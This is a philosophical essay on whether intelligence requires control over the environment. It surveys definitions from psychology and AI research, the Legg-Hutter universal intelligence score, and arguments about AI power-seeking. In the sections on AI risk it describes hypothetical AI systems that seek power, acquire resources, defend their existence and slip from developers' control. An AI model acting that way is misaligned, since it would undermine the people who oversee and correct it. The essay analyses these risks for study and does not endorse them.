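# Does intelligence require control over the environment?

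## The question and the terms it turns on

Intelligence usually refers to a set of mental abilities that includes learning, reasoning, planning and solving problems. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have defined it in many ways, and they disagree about whether the definition should include influence over the outside world. Some consider a being intelligent to the extent that it can achieve its goals. Others define intelligence by what happens inside a mind and treat any effect on the world as a separate matter.

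Ordinary examples support both answers. A ruler with an army and an inherited title can redraw the borders of a continent without being brilliant, while a brilliant mathematician can spend forty years changing very little outside a notebook. If intelligence is the ability to get one's way, the ruler seems more intelligent than the mathematician. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) objects to that definition for roughly this reason in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. The mathematician seems to lack an army rather than a mental skill. But someone who could never achieve anything she wanted, whatever tools she had, would be hard to call a genius.

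Both reactions are reasonable. Whether they conflict depends on what "control" and "power" mean.

### Control, power and power-seeking

Control is making what happens depend on one's own choices. A driver controls her car because it would have gone left if she had turned the wheel left. A farmer who hopes for rain and gets it has not controlled the weather, because the rain did not depend on his choices. *Power and luck* (2012) discusses a definition of power by the political theorist Brian Barry that includes this requirement. For Barry, a powerful person can change outcomes from what they would have been, in the direction she desires. Philosophers of action similarly distinguish two senses of "able", a distinction the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) credits to Alfred Mele. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six in the thin sense that she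 did it, but not in the sense that requires control over the result.

Power is the ability to bring about any of a wide range of outcomes, whether or not anyone uses it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), a mathematical paper on artificial agents, defines it similarly, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives a person power in this sense, and physical restraint takes it away.

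Power-seeking is a tendency to act so as to gain or keep power. Someone's abilities do not imply that she has this tendency.

A woman with two hundred thousand dollars in savings has power even if she never touches the money, because she could buy a boat, retrain as a nurse, or put a nephew through college. If she buys the boat, she uses her power and has less of it afterwards. We can't tell from either fact whether she seeks power. She may have inherited the money and find it a nuisance. Or she may have worked weekends for ten years to get it, either to buy the boat or because she likes to watch the balance grow. Her brother, who owns nothing and buys lottery tickets every Friday, seeks power without having any.

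The conditional analysis, an old and much-criticized philosophical theory of ability, holds that a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. This definition separates being able to do something from trying to do it, because a person can meet the condition without ever trying.

A person can also have an ability without being in a position to use it. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court, with no racquet or ball, still knows how to serve but cannot do so right now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes her as having the general ability to serve but lacking the specific one. The mathematician with the notebook may likewise have the general ability to change the world but lack the specific one.

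The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin draws a related distinction that fits software especially well. Narrow abilities depend only on how an agent is built, so exact duplicates share them, while wide abilities also depend on the agent's surroundings. Suppose an engineer runs two copies of the same program, one with internet access and one on an isolated machine. The connected copy can bring about far more, but hardly anyone would call it more intelligent. So if intelligence includes some ability to control the world, it must be a narrow ability that the disconnected copy also has, something it could do if it had the means.

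### Parts, means and accompaniments

Control is part of intelligence if it is a constitutive feature, meaning that it belongs to what intelligence is and nothing could be intelligent without it. Having three sides is constitutive of being a triangle, but hearts are a more useful comparison because they are less clear-cut.

William Harvey, the seventeenth-century physician, wrote that the chief function of the heart is to pump blood. If a heart is by definition an organ for pumping, then pumping is constitutive of hearts. For the animal as a whole, pumping is instrumental, because it is a means of getting oxygen to the tissues, and a machine can do the same job during surgery. The thumping sound is merely correlated with pumping, and a silent heart could work just as well. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) points out that the pumping of ancestral hearts, unlike their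 thumping, helped to bring about the hearts of today.

A heart that has stopped is harder to classify. Most people still call it a heart, which is awkward for anyone who holds that pumping is what makes it one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) surveys literature that deals with this in several ways. Paul Davies objects that if function alone decides what counts as a heart, a malfunctioning heart is not a heart. Ema Sullivan-Bissett replies by letting structure help decide. On Robert Cummins's account, a heart with a hole in its septum that circulates too little blood to sustain life lacks the function rather than malfunctioning.

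"Hearts pump" is false of a stopped heart, but "hearts pump when nothing is wrong with them" may well be true. Defenders of constitutive claims about intelligence, which say what intelligence consists of, usually answer counterexamples with a similar qualification. But if they add a new qualification for every counterexample, no case could test the claim, and the dispute becomes one about how to use a word.

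### Four claims about intelligence and control

Four different claims can hide behind the remark that intelligence and control go together.

- The capacity claim: being intelligent includes being able to control outcomes when given the means.
- The drive claim: being intelligent includes a tendency to seek power.
- The means claim: power-seeking is no part of intelligence, but intelligent agents with most goals have reason to seek power.
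- The correlation claim: intelligence and control often occur together, and neither requires the other.

The capacity claim and the drive claim are constitutive, so they cover every possible case. A single clear counterexample is enough to refute either one, and it can be hypothetical as long as its description is coherent.

To refute the capacity claim, a critic has to describe a being that is plainly intelligent but could not make anything depend on its choices, even if it had hands, tools and time. A prisoner in solitary confinement and the mathematician are not counterexamples, because they lack only the means.

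The drive claim is easier to refute, because a single intelligent being with no tendency to gain or keep power would be a counterexample. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) describes something close to one in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He imagines an AI system in charge of an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but its objectives are faulty, and it plans, strategically and well, to send electricity to only one of them. Its model of the world is good enough to represent what gaining more power would do for that plan, but it never considers plans that involve seeking power. A defender of the drive claim could answer that a planner with this blind spot is not fully intelligent. The answer has some force, since a chess player who never considered sacrificing her queen would be weaker for it. But the defender needs an independent reason to count the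 gap as a shortfall in intelligence, and without one is only adding another condition to the claim.

A single counterexample, such as a hermit who wants only to be left alone in a hut, does much less to weaken the means claim, because that claim is about most goals. A critic would have to show that, for most goals, more power does not help in the situations that matter. The means claim also says that power-seeking is not part of intelligence, so a critic could also refute it by showing that the drive claim is true. The means claim is closely related to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means, such as resources and survival, are useful for most final goals.

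The meaning of "most" depends on how goals are counted. Turner and colleagues note that their measure of power changes with the assumed distribution of goals. If we assume the agent is certain to want one particular dead end, the measure gives that dead end the maximum score. An agent with a reason to seek power also might not act on it, because it might not notice that power would help or might have a stronger reason not to seek it.

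The correlation claim allows for individual exceptions, such as a dull tyrant or a powerless genius, just as tall people are heavier on average although some of them are thin. Only a comparison across many individuals or species could show that intelligence and control do not go together, though an argument that one requires the other would also refute the claim. Because the correlation claim concerns the control that beings actually exercise, it can be true alongside the capacity claim. Intelligence might include the capacity to control things and still be a poor guide to how much control anyone ends up with.

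### What hangs on the answer for AI

If the drive claim were true, a highly intelligent system would seek power by definition, whatever its goals or training, and the only way to avoid power-seeking machines would be to build unintelligent ones. The physicist Alex Wissner-Gross goes further and suggests, in io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, that intelligence may emerge from the effort to take control.

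If only the means claim is true, the forecast depends on whether more power would serve the system's goals in its situation, and on whether the system would recognise the opportunity and take it. Carlsmith likewise treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim, not a conceptual one. He allows that ordinary training might instil habits of thought that steer away from plans to gain power, since developers will presumably select against any power-seeking they can observe. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by the security association ASIS International, says that humans are more likely to lose control of AI systems whose goals conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society.

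Someone can reject the idea that intelligence seeks power by definition and still think the danger is serious, as Carlsmith does. By "more intelligent" he means better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. He expressly leaves out broader notions such as "achieving objectives", so nothing about power is built into his definition. In 2021 he still put the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. He stresses that these numbers are rough and subjective. His concern rests on further premises about how people will build and deploy these systems.

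### Agents, rewards and a building with four exits

In formal work on intelligence and power, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, and its environment is everything those actions may affect. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on its observations, such as "carry an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 50%". A reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing by some standard, which an engineer may choose. The agent need not feel or want the reward, and a different standard can give the same behaviour a different score.

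Two more terms come from information theory. A bit is the amount of information that settles a question with two equally likely answers, such as which way a fair coin landed. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain an outcome is. It is the sum of *p* log₂(1/*p*) over all possible outcomes, where *p* is the probability of each. Entropy is one bit for a fair coin, zero for a two-headed coin, and about 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, because its result is easier to predict than a fair coin's. Physicists use a closely related quantity for the number of arrangements available to a physical system.

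For example, an agent might start in a room with two doors. The left door leads to a hall with three exits, A, B and C. The right door leads only to exit D. The agent can't go back through either door. In this four-exit example, the environment is the building, "go left, then leave by B" is a policy, and a reward might be 1 for leaving by B and 0 for any other exit. Turner and colleagues illustrate their theorems on a similar toy map, where one direction offers the agent more options than the other.

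Even this small building is enough to distinguish an agent that wants options from one that only passes through them. An agent whose goal is exit B goes through the left door, but so does an agent that has no destination and likes having a choice of exits. An observer who saw only that first step could not tell them apart. The difference appears when the reward moves to D. An agent that knows the building will now go right if it cares only about the reward, giving up the other three exits. If it still goes left, it wants something besides the reward.

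## What verbal definitions say about the environment

Most definitions of intelligence are a sentence or two of ordinary prose. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy of them. The word "environment" appears in four of the eighteen from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, six of the thirty-five from psychologists, and ten of the eighteen from AI researchers. AI researchers may use it more often because anyone who builds a machine has to decide what to connect it to. But the word alone doesn't show that a definition requires control over the environment, because a being can cope with its surroundings without changing them.

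### Fitting in, changing things, or leaving

David Wechsler, whose intelligence tests psychologists still use, defined intelligence in 1958 as a capacity to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment. A person can deal effectively with part of the environment without changing it. A woman who moves her chair into the shade, for example, has no effect on the sun but controls whether she burns. Wechsler's definition therefore supports the capacity claim, though the control may extend only to what happens to the person.

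The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described intelligence as an interaction between experience and the mental frameworks, or schemata, that a person uses to make sense of it. A person assimilates new experience by fitting it into an existing framework, and accommodates it by changing the framework. A small child who calls a cat "dog" is assimilating, and she accommodates when she learns that cats are something else. Piaget's wording mentions the environment but gives hardly any support to the capacity claim, because all the adjusting happens in the mind.

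Adaptation alone can't be enough for intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

Some definitions mention changing the environment. According to the 2006 *Encyclopedia Britannica*, a person can adapt by changing herself, changing the environment, or finding a new one. Merriam-Webster's dictionary includes "manipulate one's environment" but follows it with "or to think abstractly", so someone who only thinks abstractly still counts as intelligent.

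The psychologist Robert Sternberg (1984) made the same three responses the core of a theory. In the part that concerns everyday life, he defines intelligent behaviour as purposefully adapting to, shaping and selecting the real-world environments that matter to a person's life. People normally adapt first. If the environment doesn't fit their values, aptitudes or interests, they may try to shape it, and if that fails they may look for another one. A nurse whose night shifts ruin her sleep might start with earplugs and blackout curtains. If those don't help, she could ask the ward manager for a different rota, and if the manager refuses, she could take a job at a day clinic.

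Shaping is plainly control over the environment, since the rota now depends on what the nurse did. Selection is also control, because an agent that picks the right-hand door in the four-exit example decides where it ends up, even though it doesn't change the building. Lancaster University's short reference page *Intelligence* rightly treats Wechsler's and Sternberg's definitions as similar, but only Sternberg's makes changing the environment an explicit part of intelligence. Of the psychologists' definitions in this group, Sternberg's gives the capacity claim the most support.

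Sternberg's account gives the drive claim almost no support. In his account, people shape their environment when it fits them badly, so a nurse who likes her rota has no reason to try to change it. Selecting a new environment can even reduce a person's power. A government minister who resigns to teach in a village school may find a much better fit but have far less influence. The account isn't quite the means claim either, because shaping gives people a better fit, which may or may not include more options.

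Sternberg later preferred the term "successful intelligence", which he described as skill in achieving whatever a person wants from life within their sociocultural context. For one person that might be good grades, and for another a career in basketball or music. His fuller version adds that people do this by making the most of their strengths and making up for their weaknesses, in order to adapt to, shape and select environments. The mathematician with the notebook does well by this standard if she wanted theorems. The ruler with the inherited army is harder to place, because he gets what he wants but "skill" has to exclude what the army does for him. In real life, it is very hard to tell how much of someone's success was skill.

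### Definitions that stay inside the head

In 1997 the psychologist Linda Gottfredson published a statement on mainstream intelligence research, signed by 52 experts. It defines intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves, among other things, reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. This list of abilities doesn't mention the environment.

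Of the abilities in Gottfredson's list, planning and problem-solving come closest to requiring control over the environment. Someone can solve a chess puzzle in a newspaper without touching a piece, but if she can find mate in three on paper, she could presumably also play it on a board. A person with every ability in the list, plus hands, tools and the patience to carry out a plan, could control a good deal of her environment. Under Gottfredson's definition, the capacity for control is therefore a likely consequence of intelligence but not part of it.

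Verbal definitions give less support to the claim that intelligence includes a desire for power. The British psychologist Cyril Burt, whom Legg and Hutter also quote, called intelligence an intellectual quality, as opposed to an emotional or moral one. He said that testers try to rule out the effects of a child's "zeal, interest, industry, and the like". If testers succeed in removing motivation from the measurement, they also remove any desire for power.

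Legg and Hutter reply to definitions like Gottfredson's that reasoning, planning and learning all help an agent to achieve its goals, and that an agent without any one of them would cope with fewer situations. So they treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities, which is success at achieving goals in a wide range of environments. One advantage of this definition is that it can cover minds that succeed through abilities humans don't have.

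Someone may have all the abilities and never produce the effect, because she wants nothing or can't be bothered. Legg and Hutter accept that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" with no objective, or with no desire to affect its environment. They set this possibility aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequence. That is a good reason to leave it out of a test, but a poor reason to say that it isn't intelligence. A psychologist who agreed with Gottfredson could accept everything Legg and Hutter say about measurement without changing her definition.

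John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which falls between these positions. The ruler has an army and the mathematician doesn't, but that difference isn't computational, so it doesn't count toward intelligence. This definition is close to the capacity claim, because it excludes the agent's external means and keeps what the agent itself contributes.

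### Skill and the speed of acquiring it

A critic could say that all of this concerns what a mind can do now, when what matters is how fast it can learn to do something else. The AI researcher Chollet (2019) argues along these lines in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. An engineer can give a machine almost any level of skill by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited practice. When a human plays chess well, we can infer that she is good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer the same about a strong chess program, and some of the intelligence it shows may belong to its programmers.

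Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. His measure is relative to a range of tasks and accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from anything it practised. Suppose two people who have never sailed take lessons, and one can bring a dinghy home in a crosswind after three lessons while the other needs thirty. A year later both sail equally well, so they have the same control over the boat, but by Chollet's measure the first is still more intelligent with respect to sailing.

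Chollet's formal version makes the separation sharper. It has a task, which generates situations and scores the responses, and an intelligent system, which writes a "skill program" to handle the task. During a training phase, the system sees situations and feedback and keeps rewriting the program. In the evaluation phase, the finished program handles new situations without any further involvement from the system. Under this measure, the intelligence belongs to the system that produced the program, whatever control the program has during evaluation. Chollet calls this split a conceptual device and adds that in real life the whole system would go on learning while it acted.

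Chollet's definition can involve control over the environment but does not require it. A response may change the state of the task, as a move changes a chess position. But in Chollet's own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the solver studies a few examples of how one grid turns into another and then produces the missing grid. Each puzzle is independent of the last, so no answer affects what comes next. Whether the capacity claim follows from the definition therefore depends on which tasks the definition covers. The correlation claim fits better, because a good learner will usually come to control more things, though extensive control may only reflect a lot of practice.

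Chollet assumes that the system aims to write good programs and says he does not model what drives it to do so. He wants a definition that researchers can use, and says he isn't attempting the "one true" definition. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, one of the two speakers agrees that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. That doubt seems right, because a judge who took thirty years to become wise isn't obviously less intelligent than one who took ten and then stopped improving.

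### General AI and how much of it is agency

People who define artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of things people can do, have to take a position on agency because they want to know when such a system exists.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten broad areas, such as reasoning, long-term memory storage and visual processing. These come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each area is worth 10% of a total score, and 100% signifies AGI. By the paper's scoring, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) reached 27% and GPT-5 (2025) reached 57%, with 0% for storing new long-term memories.

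Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills because they want to measure the mind, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Planning accounts for 1% of the total score. Their sample question asks for a fourteen-day trip to London, Bucharest and Reykjavik that uses only the direct flights available and gets the traveller to Bucharest in time to meet a friend. A system earns the mark by producing a correct itinerary and doesn't have to carry it out. A system that couldn't plan at all could still score 99%, just short of AGI.

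They also define "Self-Sustaining AI", which can operate by itself indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, and they list it among the kinds of AI that may arrive before or after AGI. So they think a system could be generally intelligent without being able to gain or hold power, or wanting to. This contradicts the drive claim about as directly as a definition can. It also gives little support to the capacity claim, beyond the point that already applied to Gottfredson's list.

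*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, argues that readers can infer from the structure of the tests that autonomous agency isn't required, but that the definition doesn't settle whether performance in response to prompts is enough. A student who answered every exam question correctly but never did anything unless asked would not be a typical well-educated adult.

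Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, propose "Levels of AGI", which grades a system by how well it performs and how widely, and rates autonomy on a separate scale. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, "expert" means the 90th percentile, and "superhuman" means better than everyone. The autonomy scale runs from a human doing everything, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent.

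Morris and colleagues say that progress in capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy without determining them. Designers and users decide how much to hand over, and they may have reasons to hand over less than they could. The owner of a car that can drive itself anywhere might still take the wheel because she enjoys driving. The dependence runs mostly one way, although Morris and colleagues call the two scales correlated, which sounds like the correlation claim. A fully autonomous system is unlikely to work well unless it is very capable, but a very capable system can work with little autonomy.

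"Levels of AGI" rates a system by its potential, whether or not it has been deployed. Two copies of one program, one online and one on an isolated machine, would get the same grade. Shane Legg, one of the two people who defined intelligence as achieving goals, also co-wrote this paper, which treats independence from human direction as a separate question. The positions are compatible, since a system can be very good at achieving goals that a person gives it one at a time.

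Other definitions of AGI do include agency. OpenAI's charter, which Morris and colleagues discuss, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn the money into $1 million within several months. Since money is a form of power, passing this test requires the ability to gain power, but not an inclination to do so, because the tester supplies the goal. Suleyman called what he was testing "artificial capable intelligence", a name that fits this distinction. Morris and colleagues worry that a test which targets profit alone could introduce its own risks.

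More recent work has not settled on one answer. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) is a follow-up to "Levels of AGI" that starts over from a taxonomy of human cognition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the question of whether AGI has to be agentic and describes "oracles", systems that might answer questions at a superintelligent level without pursuing goals of their own. Even a hypothetical oracle would be a counterexample to the drive claim.

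### Prediction and steering

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define intelligence as the work of predicting and steering the world. Steering means acting to bring about a chosen result, and it includes planning, design and getting around obstacles. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the book's online supplement, compares intelligence to an engine. Rocket engines and hamster muscles have very little in common inside, but both count as engines because they turn another form of energy into motion. By their definition, anything that does the work of predicting and steering is likewise intelligent, however it works inside.

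The two kinds of work differ in how far there is a right answer. Predictions have one, and there is a good way to score them, but some scoring rules reward overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a blue sky is 0.8, and her score is the probability she gave to whatever happened. On average, announcing 0.8 earns her 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64, which leaves out the second product), while announcing that blue is certain earns her 0.8.

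Suppose instead that her score is the logarithm of that probability. In base 2, an honest 0.8 now scores −0.72 on average and an exaggerated 0.9 scores −0.79. If she claims certainty, her score is minus infinity the first time the sky is grey. Honesty gives her the best average score, and her average loss of 0.72 bits is the entropy of the sky's colour, which no forecaster with the same information can avoid. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, her total score is also the same whether she answers one question about colour and wetness together or takes them separately. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the logarithmic rule is the only one with both properties.

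Minds with the same information tend to agree more as they get better at predicting, because they are predicting the same world and a better predictor puts more of its probability on what actually happens. For example, two good models of the view from a window will both put most of their probability on a blue, grey or dark sky.

Steering has no such common answer, because it includes a choice of destination. Generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled. Yudkowsky and Soares support this point with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. As they summarise it, anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or behaves as if it had probabilities and a utility function, which ranks outcomes and fixes how they trade off against each other. Evidence can show that the probabilities are wrong, but not that the utility function is wrong.

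The four-exit example involves both prediction and steering. Two agents that study the building will agree about where each door leads. If one wants to reach B and the other D, they will then walk through different doors, and each will have steered perfectly. An observer who doesn't know their targets can judge how accurate their predictions are, but not how well they steered. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that there may be objectively good ways to steer whatever the destination, just as an instructor can teach someone to drive without knowing where she will want to go.

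This definition contains the capacity claim but not the drive claim. A being that couldn't steer anything, whatever means it had, would lack half of intelligence. But Stockfish, a chess program that Yudkowsky and Soares use as an example, steers a chessboard towards checkmate better than any human without trying to control anything else. A mind could also steer skilfully towards giving up its power. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also need the means claim to get from steering to power-seeking.

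### Is the conclusion hidden in the definition?

A hostile review of the book, Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of a "linguistic sleight of hand". In the reviewer's view they merge understanding and acting, two distinct capacities, into one word. The accusation goes roughly like this:

1. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world.
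2. Anything very intelligent must therefore be very good at steering the world.
3. So any sufficiently intelligent system is, by definition, an agent that shapes the world.
4. What looked like a hypothesis about how certain AI systems might behave is then a tautology about all of them, and no evidence could count against it.

The reviewer adds cases of understanding or prediction without control. An economist can understand markets without directing them. Google Maps can predict a commute but can't drive the car or clear the road. He says that language models only predict the next element in a sequence, and that the "agentic" products companies build from them rely on conventional, hand-made components to set goals and carry out plans.

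Yudkowsky and Soares say that prediction and steering are what *they* mean by "intelligence", that they have no problem with other definitions in other contexts, and that "words are just words". They suggest that readers who find the word misleading think of "artificial prediction and steering" whenever they write "artificial intelligence". Their definition also doesn't specify what a system steers towards, so it doesn't by itself imply that the system will steer towards anything harmful.

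One way to test this answer is to replace the word with an invented term, such as "presteerer", for a system that both predicts and steers well. The book would then need to show that companies are going to build very powerful presteerers, that nobody will be able to choose their targets reliably, and that a powerful presteerer with the wrong target would be fatal. Someone could deny any of these claims about the world without contradicting herself, so the objection fails as a charge of circularity against the whole argument.

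The reviewer's own example of markets also counts against the claim that the definition implies harm. Markets meet the definition because they predict scarcity through prices and steer resources to where people value them most, yet he credits them with unprecedented prosperity.

The third step of the accusation also conflates steering *something* with steering *the world*. Stockfish, for example, steers only a chessboard. How much a system can steer, and where, is a factual question about that system.

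The objection does apply to how people use the word "intelligent" when they count evidence. Suppose a language model passes a bar exam and everyone agrees that it is intelligent. They may be right in the everyday sense. But a reader who then applies the book's definition and concludes that the model must be good at steering has switched meanings, and the exam gave her no grounds for that conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares can define the word however they like, but a definition can't establish whether a particular system steers. They give a separate reason to expect steering, which is that very good prediction itself takes planning and experiment, but that is a claim about how minds work and the definition doesn't support it.

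The reviewer's statement that language models only predict is also empirical. It described bare text predictors better than it describes the systems that developers now train directly on long tasks with tools, where some of the planning happens inside the trained network. To find out whether such a system steers, someone would have to put obstacles in its way and see whether it still reaches its goal. Stockfish passes that test at chess, since it nearly always reaches checkmate whatever its human opponent tries.

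## Intelligence as achieving goals: the Legg-Hutter score

Putting obstacles in a system's way can show whether it can reach one particular goal. To compare a chess program with a dog or a person, a tester would need many goals, many kinds of obstacle and a way to add up the results. Legg and Hutter proposed a formula for calculating that total in 2007.

Legg and Hutter started from ten definitions of human intelligence, including Wechsler's and one of Sternberg's, and looked for shared features. The definitions describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. They connect intelligence with success or profit, which implies a goal, though not any particular one. They also stress learning and adapting, which would be pointless if the individual fully knew its environment in advance. Legg and Hutter combined these features into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability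 to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

The words "wide range" exclude specialists. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers rebuilt it.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) classes Legg and Hutter's definition as one based on the relationship between agent and environment. It also discusses a related definition by the AI researcher Pei Wang, which requires the agent to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter leave limited resources out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

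### From a sentence to a formula

A tester can't explain a goal to a dog, or to most machines, so Legg and Hutter use rewards, as animal trainers do. In each cycle the agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and then chooses an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can, and the environment determines what earns reward.

In one of their examples, someone repeatedly tosses two fifty-cent coins, and the agent keeps the dollar if it correctly guesses how many heads will come up. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins were heavily biased, a good agent would eventually notice and change its guess.

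One of the formula's two ingredients is V, the total reward that an agent can expect in a given environment, averaged over anything random. Which of two agents earns more can depend on how many cycles are counted. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another explores for eighty cycles at 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After a hundred cycles the explorer trails 36 to 90, but after a thousand it leads 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a cut-off by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment must therefore have its own built-in schedule, with rewards that shrink or stop.

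K measures an environment's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a very short program can print it, while a typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for each extra bit in its shortest program. A ten-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a twenty-bit environment has a weight of about one in a million. The resulting score for an agent with policy π is

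Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ. "Computable" means that a program could work out the probability of each thing the environment might do, so the environment itself can be random.

The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter give a fourth-degree polynomial that also fits those four numbers but continues with 58, which nobody would call the intelligent answer. Because simple environments count for more, an agent that expects simple patterns does better on average.

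An agent that acts at random gets a low score. Deep Blue does too, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue fails at nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions led to reward after each observation would score higher than Deep Blue.

They then improve the crude learner. One environment is a playground slide, where resting at the bottom earns a small reward, climbing earns none, and sliding down earns sixteen times the reward for resting in the same cycle. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, apart from an occasional random climb. An agent that looks two rewards ahead climbs, so it gets a higher score.

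### The agent with the highest score

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, has the highest possible score. It begins by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted as in the formula. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes how AIXI then learns by eliminating hypotheses that conflict with what has happened so far. At each step it considers every possible future under the remaining hypotheses and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

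Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. AIXI is still useful as an upper limit, because no agent can beat its weighted average, although a specialised program could beat it at a particular task. *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter co-wrote with colleagues at Google DeepMind, places human-level AI and superintelligence on a continuum that ends with AIXI.

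Even the best policy can lose. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. A player who says yes gets the note, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. By then any intelligent player is saying yes every time, while a player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence lies in choosing actions that could be expected to succeed, whether or not they do. The formula captures this because a game with such a trap is only one environment in the sum, and it gets less weight than simpler ones because it is fairly complicated.

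### Only influence over reward separates agents

Legg and Hutter also describe a very complex environment in which the reward is always at its maximum, whatever the agent does. AIXI does no better there than an agent that does nothing.

The same is true whenever the reward doesn't depend on the agent's actions. Every policy then has the same V, so the environment adds the same amount to every score. If we subtract one agent's score from another's, all such environments cancel:

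Υ(π₁) − Υ(π₂) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × [V(π₁, μ) − V(π₂, μ)].

The remaining environments are those where the two policies earn different rewards, which can happen only if reward depends on what the agent does. Any lead one agent has over another therefore comes from influence over reward.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe a "heaven" where the reward is always 1 and a "hell" where it is always 0. Both environments are computable, so they are included in the sum, but an agent's reward in either one gives no information about the agent.

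This gives the capacity claim some support. An agent that understood every environment perfectly but always produced the same output would score the same as a device built to produce only that output. Understanding affects the score only if it changes the agent's actions and those actions affect its reward.

The difference can be very small, though. In the coin game, the guess affects who keeps the coins but not how they land. Leike and Hutter discuss sequence prediction, where an agent names the next digit and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. Its predictions don't change the sequence, so it controls only its reward.

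Legg and Hutter criticise intelligence tests made up entirely of tasks like this, because success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". But their own sum includes such tasks, so an agent that was superb at predicting digits and no better than chance at everything else would still score higher than a random agent. It would score well below AIXI, because in environments like the playground slide an agent has to change its own situation now to get more reward later.

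So the score supports only a weak version of the capacity claim. To do better than another agent, an agent must be able to influence its reward, which may be only a mark on a test. To get close to the maximum, it must also be able to use larger kinds of control when an environment offers them. No score implies control over everything, and *From AGI to ASI* stresses that even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, because it would still have to wait for experiments to run and could not observe or control the physical world with unlimited precision.

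This control is also a narrow ability, in Vihvelin's sense. The agent in the formula is only a policy, and its body, tools and network cables are part of the environment. The online and isolated copies of one program therefore have the same score, and a ruler's army adds nothing to his. It is less clear whether the computer that runs the program belongs to the agent or to the environment. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) points out that measured intelligence depends on hardware as well as on the algorithm. A program that takes an hour to answer on an old laptop may in practice be unable to follow the policy it follows on a fast machine.

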